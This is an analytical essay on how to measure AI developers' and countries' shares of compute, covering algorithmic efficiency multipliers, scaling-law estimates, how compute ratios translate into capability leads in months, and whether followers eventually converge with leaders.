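Ownership matters most for bargaining power between companies. When a contract ends, a cloud provider can raise its prices or favour its own lab, and a developer that rents all its compute has to accept the terms or find another supplier. But a long contract can protect the developer for years, so the provider's share of compute can overstate its immediate bargaining power.

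Location shows which government can inspect a data centre, tax it or seize it in a crisis. But a state can also control what happens in a foreign data centre if the operator needs its chips. The November rule, for example, applies to American chips in other countries.

Measuring influence through the models themselves requires another count, based on whose models the compute runs. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services are helping Chinese models spread. This compute is American by owner and location, but some of it should count as China's if the question is whose models other countries come to rely on.

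## What do gains in algorithmic efficiency do to compute shares?

Whether analysts count chips by owner, by user or by location, they treat a chip as worth the same in anyone's hands. Effective compute corrects for differences in method by multiplying an actor's raw compute, C, by its efficiency multiplier, m. An actor's effective share is its own effective compute divided by the total for the group:

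effective share of actor i = (Cᵢ × mᵢ) ÷ Σ(Cⱼ × mⱼ)

The symbol Σ means adding up over every actor j in the group.

Suppose again that A has 80 chips and B has 20, and that someone publishes a method that triples what any developer gets from a chip. Effective compute rises to 240 for A and 60 for B, but B's share is still 20 percent because both totals grew by the same factor. If B instead discovers the method and keeps it secret, B has 60 units of effective compute to A's 80, and its share rises from 20 to 43 percent without it buying any chips.

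Fast progress in methods therefore doesn't by itself make compute share a bad measure. Such progress changes effective shares only when some actors have better methods than others, which depends largely on how well developers keep their techniques secret. But the faster methods improve, the larger the advantage a head start gives. If methods improve r-fold each year and B gets every improvement t years before A, B's multiplier is rᵗ times A's. With a six-month head start, B's multiplier is 1.7 times A's if methods improve threefold a year, and 3.2 times A's if they improve tenfold.

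### How to measure a multiplier

Developers measure multipliers with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of training runs of different sizes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets out one developer's procedure. The developer first trains a "ladder" of models of increasing size with its existing recipe. It records each model's loss, which is its error in predicting text it has not seen, and fits the curve

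L(C) = a·Cᵇ + c

Here C is training compute, a is positive, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. The developer then trains a model with the new method, and works out from the curve how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. Dividing that by the compute the new method actually used gives the multiplier:

m = [(L − c) ÷ a]^(1/b) ÷ C

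Because b is close to zero, it takes a lot of compute to match a small improvement in loss. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found a b of about −0.093 for their own models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and they cite −0.154 from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues that used different data. If a new method cuts the removable part of the loss, L − c, by 10 percent, the multiplier is 3.1 when b is −0.093 but only 2.0 when b is −0.154. The multiplier can therefore be far off even when the error in the curve is modest.

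Beam's developer tests every change at several sizes and accepts it only if the gain holds across them. Outsiders can't run such tests on a company's secret training recipe, so they have to infer the pace of progress from finished models, and often they must also estimate how much compute those models were trained with.

### How fast do methods improve?

For some time, the standard estimate was that algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reached this estimate by fitting a scaling law to about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. The law assumes that each parameter and each piece of training data contributes more to performance every year. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute had still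 contributed more to better performance than algorithms had.

That scaling law assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, one of its lead authors, later called this "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and reported a calculation by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. The assumption is an even bigger problem for anyone studying compute shares, because efficiency can't change developers' shares if their methods are equally good. The estimate therefore assumes an answer to the question an analyst would want to investigate.

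Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that capability rises by a fixed amount, k, for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. It estimates k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe, and attributes the industry's improvement beyond what compute explains to better methods. On average, k was 0.168 and better methods added 0.297 points of capability a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

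The estimate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on which of Meta's models are used to estimate k. The LLaMA 2 family implies fourfold progress a year, and the LLaMA 3.1 family implies twentyfold. A low k means that more compute adds little capability, so methods must account for more of the improvement.

A simpler approach is to pick a level of capability and track the least training compute that anyone has used to reach it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025. It estimates that the compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year across capability levels, and by a weighted average of about 60-fold. Estimates for single levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, which suggests that the method is fragile. One critic argued that the result depended mainly on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models trained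 with unusually large amounts of compute. When Scher removed both, the median stayed the same and the average was 44-fold.

Scher calls this catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Followers can use distillation, which Epoch AI points out lets a developer reach existing capabilities with less compute but not go beyond them with the same compute. The catch-up rate therefore probably overstates the progress that leaders can use.

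The lowest figure comes from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han took a public model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on different combinations of the two. Recipes and data together improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year, but they warn that their models were too small to show many of the gains.

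The table shows what each estimate would mean for B, which has 20 percent of raw compute, if its methods were six months ahead of A's.

| Estimate | Progress per year | Value of a six-month lead | B's effective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.6× | 1.3× | 24% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 1.4× | 27% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 paper | 3× | 1.7× | 30% |
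| Ho and colleagues, 2025 paper | 6× | 2.4× | 38% |
| Anson Ho's best guess, for Epoch AI | 10× | 3.2× | 44% |
| Scher, median catch-up rate | 16× | 4.0× | 50% |

An analyst who knew exactly how far ahead B's methods were still couldn't say whether B was far behind A or level with it. Published summaries don't settle the matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts efficiency gains at 2- to 6-fold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives 3- to 60-fold. Ho puts an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold around his own guess.

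### Gains that grow with scale

Even if everyone has the same methods, the efficiency multiplier cancels out only if those methods help large and small developers equally. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important methods don't help both equally.

They began by swapping out individual parts of a small Transformer. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so combining individually measured gains in this way overstates progress. The 7.9-fold gain is far too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies.

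They propose scale as the explanation. When they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolate that at 2023 compute budgets, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352-fold gain. A later change in how developers balance model size against training data gives another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the total 3,360-fold gain. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

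A published method can therefore widen the gap between actors. Suppose a new design doubles the value of compute at B's scale but triples it at A's. Effective compute is then 40 for B and 240 for A, and A's share rises from 80 to 86 percent even though both use the same method. The benefit depends on how much compute an actor can put into one training run, so a country that splits its chips among many companies would benefit less than its national total suggests.

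Those figures measure both actors against the old design. Measured against the new one, which both now use, A's share is still 80 percent. An effective share therefore means little without a stated baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that rates of progress also depend on the baseline. A series of increasingly large modern models appears to gain about 63 percent in efficiency a year compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary Transformers.

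Scale also affects who discovers better algorithms. A method that helps only in large models may show little benefit in a small test, so finding it takes large experiments. This supports Anthropic's claim that an advantage in compute leads to an advantage in algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a developer has enough training compute to use them. In that case, B's secret threefold gain might help B very little.

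The case that progress favours the compute-rich is fairly good for changes in a model's design, however, but much weaker for progress as a whole. Epoch AI notes that Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and under 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, but drew conclusions about models trained with as much as 10²³. They also ran no experiments on data, and Patel and Han suggest that gains from better data may favour small developers. Small models have little room to store what they learn, so carefully chosen training text helps them a great deal, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data improved efficiency 12-fold over six years, while better recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

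### Wider access and new capabilities

Even when effective shares stay fixed, efficiency gains change what each actor can do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects. Through the access effect, a given capability becomes cheaper, so more actors can reach it. Through the performance effect, a given budget buys more capability, so the largest investors reach new capabilities first. The paper's definition of efficiency includes cheaper chips as well as better algorithms.

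Suppose a capability such as finding serious flaws in banking software takes 80 units of effective compute. A has 80 units and can do it today, but B has only 20 and can't. If shared methods improve fourfold, their shares stay at 80 and 20 percent, but B now has 80 units and can find the flaws too. A now has 320 units and may be able to do something else that B can't.

How long B has to wait depends on how fast methods improve. If neither developer buys more chips, a fourfold improvement takes 15 months at threefold a year and 7 months at tenfold. The wait is shorter if both are also adding chips. This helps explain Liang Wenfeng's estimate that DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders with one-twentieth of their compute. If everyone's methods improve threefold a year and everyone's compute grows 3.3-fold, the recent growth rate of world capacity, effective compute grows about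 tenfold a year. A developer with one-twentieth of the leaders' compute then reaches their present level in 16 months, or in 12 months if methods improve sixfold a year. DeepSeek's short lag is therefore not proof that it uses its chips better than the leaders do. It may also have shortened the lag by learning from their models.

Whether A's continuing lead gives it power depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues point out that a leader may briefly have a monopoly when a small increase in performance makes a new ability possible. Being slightly better may also be enough to win a contest in which one side gains what the other loses, such as a lawsuit or high-speed trading. But some tasks have a ceiling on useful performance. Software could recognise handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, and further improvement was then worth almost nothing. As more actors reach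 a ceiling, the leader loses its advantage in quality, although it may keep its customers by building AI into products they already use.

This account assumes that all actors get the same efficiency gains, keep their spending constant and use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that the largest investors have increased their spending faster and may keep some advances to themselves, both of which would widen the gap. If a leader releases its model for anyone to download, the gap closes at once.

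The access effect matters most for abilities that are dangerous no matter who has them. *The Closing Window* warns that as training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could be trained on small computing clusters that no government monitors. An actor with a negligible share of world compute could then do serious harm.

### Reasoning, distillation and inference

Many analysts and regulators compare models by the total FLOP used to train them. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind, explains why this worked better in the past. When officials drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training (the main stage in which a model learns to predict text) took 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and more of it reliably produced a more capable model.

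Developers also use reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. A FLOP used this way can add far more capability than one used for more pre-training. OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10 percent more training compute than GPT-4o, the model that Epoch AI believes it was built on. Yet o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48 percent. Some of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering. Still, the two models would look almost equal if compared only by total training FLOP.

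The sum also leaves out compute spent on other models used to make the finished one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute, but training it required the teacher. Developers also use models to write training text and to grade other models' answers during training. Generating text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model.

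These omissions matter a lot in a FLOP count for a single model, but less in a count of all of an actor's compute. If A trains a teacher model and then a student, it uses its 80 chips for both, and the count includes all of them. Distillation from a rival is the exception. If B trains its model on the outputs of A's model, B benefits from compute that a count of B's own chips leaves out.

Inference is a further complication because a model can make up for less training by generating more tokens (short pieces of text) before it answers. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimated this trade-off in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, during a fellowship with the technical governance team of MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 1.6 million tokens instead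 of 111,000 to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond. That is 14 times as many, although Ruiloba Portilla's summary gives 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times. Both figures are rough because the data are sparse.

As models used more thinking tokens, their scores eventually levelled off, and models with more training compute did better at every token budget. The benefit of thinking longer also varied by task. One comparison covered two OpenAI models, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The model with more training compute gained five times as much from extra tokens on a test of scientific programming, but less on a different test.

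Using more inference to make up for less training makes total compute more important in one way. Suppose B's model was trained with a tenth of the compute of A's and needs 14 times as many tokens per task. If a token takes the same compute on both models, A, with four times as many chips, can complete 56 times as many tasks. The real ratio would be lower because B's model would probably be smaller and use less compute per token. But B needs the extra tokens for every task, whereas A does its extra training only once. B might therefore match A on a single hard problem and still complete far fewer tasks overall.

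The line between inference and training is also becoming less clear. A developer can have a model think at length about hard problems, keep the best answers and train the next model on them. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe whether developers do this repeatedly, but found that the cost of running a standard set of tests fell by a median of 73-fold a year, which makes such data much cheaper to produce. A count of training FLOP could miss most of the compute behind the resulting model, which a count of all the developer's chips would include.

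Once AI does part of the research, running models more efficiently can speed that research up. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, defines effective compute as the amount of research labour that a stock of chips can supply. In his model, AI progress can keep accelerating without new chips or human researchers, but only if AI becomes able to do more research tasks and also needs less compute for the tasks it can already do. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of his simulations. The figure was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. If one developer reached this sustained acceleration before its rivals and kept the results to itself, its share of effective compute could rise quickly while its share of the world's chips stayed the same.

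## How large a capability lead does extra compute buy?

Capability rises much more slowly than effective compute. If A has 80 chips and B has 20, and their methods are equally good, A's model will usually be better, but by much less than a factor of four on most measures. On some measures the gap eventually disappears, even if A keeps adding chips faster than B.

### Compute and loss

Researchers know most about loss, or prediction error, which falls with training compute along the kind of curve that developers use to measure efficiency multipliers. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version, with constants from earlier studies:

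L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is training compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is a floor that the loss can't fall below, however much compute is used. The loss above the floor follows a power law, meaning that it is proportional to C raised to a fixed power. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30 percent of the remaining loss above the floor, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by less.

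| Training compute | Loss above the floor | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 0.29 | |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.10 | 0.04 |

With four times B's compute, A has 19 percent less loss above the floor.

Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the figures to confirm that pre-training still brings gains.

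In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, not compute. The company may have used much more compute or found better methods, so the faster fall doesn't show that a given increase in compute now reduces loss by more than it used to.

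Loss also fails to measure a large part of capability. Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Two developers could therefore have models with the same loss but very different capabilities.

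### From loss to a capability index

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use a simple model to link loss to test results. Suppose that answering a question takes T tokens and that the model must get every one right. If L is the loss above the floor, the chance of getting one token right is roughly e^(−L), so the chance of a correct answer is e^(−LT). When errors are rare, the error rate ε is roughly L × T. Because L falls as a power of compute,

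log(1/ε) ≈ α × log C − a constant

where α is about 0.155. The left side measures reliability by how many times the error rate has shrunk, much as engineers do when they count the nines in 99.9 percent. Doubling compute adds the same amount to it at any scale. These are logarithmic returns: equal multiplications of compute bring equal additions to capability.

This pattern is hard to see in benchmark scores because they can't fall below 0 or rise above 100 percent. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, scores form an S-shaped curve. They barely change while the test is too hard, then climb quickly, then flatten near the top. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark to predict a model's result from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

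Ho and colleagues built the scale behind the index without using compute data, and still found that capability rises about linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This finding is better evidence for that relationship than the derivation, which treats a model's errors on different tokens as independent. But the scale averages over real differences between models. Claude models, for example, did better than it predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

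The same work suggests that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. The frontier was gaining 0.55 units a year, so the increase is worth about eight months of progress. This figure is rough, since estimates from the separate LLaMA families range from 6 to 10 months.

### The scaling paradox

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that the returns to extra compute are very poor. Ord starts from the curves in OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, where halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a millionfold increase in compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by loss, halving the loss doubles accuracy. A million is about 2 to the 20th power, so the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy. The data required rises as the 11th power.

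The millionfold figure is extreme because it is the increase in compute needed to halve the whole loss on an older curve with no floor. On the newer curve, which has a floor of 1.7, halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times the compute. No amount of compute could halve a total loss of 3 on that curve, because 1.5 is below the floor.

Ord finds the same pattern in finished products. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3, and each brought what he calls a very perceptible leap. He notes that in most fields, people would expect far more than a perceptible improvement from 70 times the resources. He adds that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for every level of quality, but the compute needed still rises just as steeply as quality improves. Methods that help large models more than small ones, such as the Transformer,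 are an exception.

According to Ord, companies keep paying for more compute because they had a lot of room to increase spending and because the value of AI may rise much faster than its technical quality. For example, a slightly more reliable model might take over a whole job instead of part of one. He writes that if revenue rises more than in proportion to compute, the result is a few companies that each invest as much as they can. So even if capability grows only logarithmically with compute, differences in income and power can be large.

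### The lead in months

A simple formula turns a compute ratio into a lead in time. Suppose A has R times as much effective compute as B, both amounts grow g-fold a year, and capability depends on nothing else. After t years, B has gᵗ times what it has now. B reaches A's present level when gᵗ = R, so

lead in years = ln R ÷ ln g

The formula is illustrative and does not estimate any real developer's lead. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold a year, g is 4.5 × 3, or 13.5. A tenfold compute advantage then gives a lead of about 11 months, and a twofold advantage gives about 3. The table shows the lead in months for other values.

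| Compute ratio R | A's share of the two | g = 3 | g = 9.8 | g = 13.5 | g = 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 8 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 80% | 15 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 91% | 25 | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| 20 | 95% | 33 | 16 | 14 | 11 |

In the slowest case, nobody adds chips and methods improve threefold a year. In the case where g is 9.8, methods improve at the same rate and compute doubles every seven months, which Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports as the recent pace for the largest single data centre. The fastest case uses the growth in effective compute that Ho and colleagues' estimates imply.

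Each doubling of the compute ratio adds the same number of months to the lead, so errors in counting chips affect the lead less than the ratio. Counts of the American advantage over China range from 3.5 to 1 for a pair of laboratories to 14 to 1 for chips owned by companies. At a g of 13.5, this fourfold difference in the ratio only doubles the lead, from 6 months to 12.

Compute share is an awkward scale for measuring a capability lead. At that growth rate, A gains less than a week by raising its share from 50 to 51 percent, but about a month by raising it from 95 to 96 percent. The first change raises the ratio of A's compute to the rest from 1 to about 1.04, while the second raises it from 19 to 24.

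When progress speeds up, the same capability gap amounts to a shorter lead in months. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier types of model. A 7-point lead is therefore worth 14 months at the old pace and 6 months at the new one. The lead in months matters most for judging how long a rival will lack a particular ability, but if the two models will compete directly, the gap in points matters more.

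The formula assumes that R is the ratio of the compute behind each side's best model, which may differ a lot from the ratio of all their chips. It also assumes that R stays fixed. If A's compute grows faster than B's, R rises and A's lead in months lengthens.

### Catching up on a fixed budget

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson examine a case in which the compute ratio grows without limit. One developer trains what they call a "meek" model, spending $1,000 on each training run, year after year. Another starts with the same budget and raises it 3.57-fold a year. Both get 1.4 times as much computing for each dollar every year, and both use methods that become 2.8 times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year for the first developer and 14-fold for the second. The difference in their losses after t years is

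gap = 1070 × [(3.9ᵗ × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14ᵗ × C₀)^(−0.155)]

where C₀ is the 10²⁰ FLOP that $1,000 buys at the start. With these numbers, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the larger developer has 70 times as much compute. After ten years it has over 300,000 times as much, but the gap has shrunk to 0.09. Its share of the pair's compute has risen from 98.6 percent to almost 100 percent, and its lead in loss has more than halved. Both developers are approaching the same floor, and the one that got close first has little left to gain.

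The timing depends on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes after about ten years.

To check whether a gap in loss reflects a gap in capability, the paper converts loss into scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The gap in scores also widens and then closes, but the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. The paper also calculates how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better. Its formula gives about 13 tokens when the gap is largest and 30 after ten years. Thirty tokens is a sentence or two, so the models would still be easy to tell apart in principle, although a human reader would need far more text.

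Real models give the theory mixed support. The gap in test scores between the best models and those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens has narrowed sharply. This shows that good models become cheap to use, but some of these may come from developers with a lot of compute. The gap appears to be constant or growing when the paper compares models by size, which is closer to comparing training budgets.

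The theory is also about learning to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for models that learn new skills through reinforcement learning, or for contests in which each side looks for situations the other handles badly.

### Measures with and without a ceiling

A year later, Fogelson and colleagues (the same three researchers and two others) found that convergence depends on how one measures capability. They again compare two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially at different rates. They call a measure meek if the gap eventually shrinks to zero, and mighty if it doesn't.

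Any measure with a ceiling, such as a test score or a win rate against a fixed opponent, is meek (the leader's advantage eventually shrinks) as long as more compute never lowers the score. The leader gets near the ceiling first, and the gap closes as the follower catches up. For example, a smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a supercomputer has no advantage left in beating humans at chess.

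If a capability measure has no ceiling, the gap between two developers closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. Suppose the developers' compute grows as aᵗ and bᵗ. The logarithms are t × ln a and t × ln b, whose difference grows but whose ratio is constant. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, so a measure that grows like log log C keeps a fixed gap. The proof requires that the measure's slope against log log C eventually either keeps rising or keeps falling, which rules out erratic curves.

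This condition is very hard to meet because log log C grows so slowly. With natural logarithms, it rises from 3.8 at 10²⁰ FLOP to only 4.5 at 10⁴⁰. A capability index that rises with log C grows much faster, so the gap between these two developers would widen forever.

The condition is easier to meet if the compute ratio stays fixed, as in the lead formula, because the same reasoning then puts the dividing line at log C. A fourfold compute advantage gives a constant lead on an index that is linear in log C, and a growing lead on any measure that rises as a power of C.

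The length of task a model can complete is an example of such a power. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures it by how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. If a task has n steps and the model fails at each with probability ε, it succeeds half the time when n is about 0.69 ÷ ε. A model with a 1 percent error rate can therefore manage about 69 steps, and one with a 0.5 percent error rate about 138. On a test of single steps, the two models would score almost the same, at 99 and 99.5 percent.

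In this model, halving the error rate or doubling the task length takes about 90 times the compute. At a g of 13.5, that increase would take 21 months, but METR found that task length doubled about every seven. The model explains why task length has no ceiling but understates how fast it grows, perhaps because reinforcement learning makes AI systems more reliable in ways that loss doesn't capture. Ho and colleagues found that task length correlates closely with their scale, which implies that ten times the compute lets AI complete tasks about four times as long.

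The next table uses the constants that Fogelson and colleagues chose for their illustration. Two developers start with the compute of GPT-4 in March 2023. One triples its spending every year, and the other keeps its spending fixed. Each pair of figures lists the bigger spender first.

| Years from the start | Ratio of effective compute | Success on one-hour tasks | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
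| 3.5 | 47 to 1 | 83% and 49% | 6 hours and 1 hour |
| 7 | 2,200 to 1 | 99% and 87% | 400 hours and 9 hours |
| 10 | 59,000 to 1 | 99.97% and 97% | 14,000 hours and 67 hours |

After ten years, the developer with the fixed budget is 4.5 years behind. It has almost caught up on one-hour tasks, but the longest tasks it can do are about 1/200 as long as its rival's. Fogelson and colleagues stress that these are stylised estimates, not forecasts.

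Which column matters depends on the user. In the paper's example, a software engineer who checks an AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be right will care less and less about having the best model. Another engineer, who wants to hand over the longest project the AI can finish with tolerable errors, will always gain from more compute. Even for one-hour tasks, a user who can't tolerate mistakes would see a large difference in the last row, where one model fails about once in 3,800 attempts and the other once in 38.

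Fogelson and colleagues conclude that if a capability has a ceiling on the measure that matters, export controls on chips only delay a rival. Otherwise, the controls can preserve a lead for as long as they last.

Convergence may also come too late to matter. The table's gap in one-hour tasks widens before it closes, and is near its widest after 3.5 years, in late 2026. A developer could use its lead to win customers or political influence that it keeps after others catch up. Gundlach and colleagues similarly warn that small groups could accumulate power before capable models become ubiquitous.

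The forecast of convergence also depends on followers getting the same improvements in chips and methods as leaders. If leaders keep their best techniques secret, followers catch up more slowly, though Fogelson and colleagues show that they still catch up on measures with a ceiling, as long as shared progress never stops completely. However, leaders can keep multiplying their spending only while revenue grows fast enough to justify it. If revenue grows too slowly, the compute gap itself may shrink.

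The analysis covers the quality of a model's work and leaves the quantity for future research. Quantity has no obvious limit, so A would keep an advantage by running more copies, even if B's models became equally good.

### Contests with one winner

Some rewards, which Fogelson and colleagues call positional, depend only on who comes first. A government contract, for example, might go to whichever model scores highest, however narrow the margin. A leader with more compute stays slightly ahead even as the gap shrinks towards zero, so it could win every such reward, even on a measure that is supposed to favour followers.

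Compute share seems a better measure of power when it only has to rank the actors correctly, but a narrow lead in compute is weak evidence of who will win. If A has 52 chips and B has 48, A's lead at a g of 13.5 is 11 days, and A could lose the contract because of a late release or an unlucky training run. When chance plays a part, A's expected reward depends on how far ahead it is, so a measure of power has to reflect the size of the lead as well as the ranking.

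### Critical mass

An actor may also need only enough compute to take part. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, applies this idea to China. Harithas estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. He argued that these totals mattered less than whether China could concentrate enough chips in one developer to match the largest American training runs. Those runs used about 100,000 chips at the time, or 2 percent of China's stock, and he thought China could go on to build clusters of several hundred thousand. He compared this with nuclear deterrence, which doesn't require as many warheads as the enemy has.

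Suppose building a frontier model takes 15 chips. B can build one with its 20 chips, whether A has 80 or 800. If the requirement rises to 25, B can no longer build one, even if its share is still 20 percent.

The number of chips needed for frontier AI keeps rising. Harithas notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips and that experts expect a single frontier model to need millions by 2030, which would be a large part of the stock he estimated for China. He concludes that concentrating chips is a good near-term strategy but will fail later unless China can greatly increase its supply. His figures for training clusters may understate the critical mass, because a developer needs compute for experiments as well as for the final training run.

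If the compute needed to compete at the frontier rises as fast as the world's total compute, it is a fixed share of that total. To stay competitive, a country then has to keep adding chips, but only fast enough to keep its share constant. Recent growth seems to fit this pattern, since the capacity of the largest data centre and the world's total capacity have both doubled about every seven months.

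An absolute amount of compute is a better measure than a share when a goal requires a fixed level of capability. A police force that wants to transcribe intercepted phone calls needs enough compute to run a good enough model, regardless of how much compute other countries have. The amount it needs also falls each year as methods improve. But a bank defending its software against AI-equipped attackers needs more capability whenever the attackers get better models, so its compute relative to theirs is more informative than the number of chips it has.

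## How much of a developer's lead comes from unpublished techniques?

The formula for a lead in months treats A's and B's methods as equally good, but in practice each developer has techniques that it doesn't publish. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much these techniques help by measuring how much better a developer's models perform than their training compute and release date would predict. It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

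### Estimating the secret sauce

The study uses each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and fits the equation

ln[y ÷ (1 − y)] = β₀ + β × log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score, adjusted for lucky guesses, and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which turns the S-shaped curve of test scores into a straight line. The term δ is the same for all models released in the same period, so it captures progress shared by the whole field. The term ν is the same for all models from one developer and is the "secret sauce" of the title. The term ε is the part of a particular model's result that the other terms don't explain.

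Dividing ν by β turns a developer's advantage into an efficiency multiplier:

m = 10^(ν/β)

The estimated β is 0.789, which means that ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. Microsoft's ν of 1.407 gives it a compute multiplier of about 60 relative to the baseline, a group of small developers. All ten major developers in the study are above that baseline, with multipliers from 2.3 for DeepSeek to 61 for Nvidia. Shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the whole period.

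Mertens and colleagues use a Shapley decomposition to see which factors account for the differences between models. This method adds the factors to the equation in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores and model-specific factors explain 47 percent. Developers and shared progress together explain the remaining fifth or so. The paper's summary gives the developers' share as 14 to 18 percent, but it reaches 34 percent in some subsets of the data.

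Compute matters far more at the frontier, according to the paper. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30 percent, and the best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85 percent. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B.

| Factor | Change in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
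| Developer | +0.3 |
| Model-specific factors | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Compute grew more than enough to explain the whole improvement. By the same method, compute accounts for 77 percent of the first model's performance and 88 percent of the second's.

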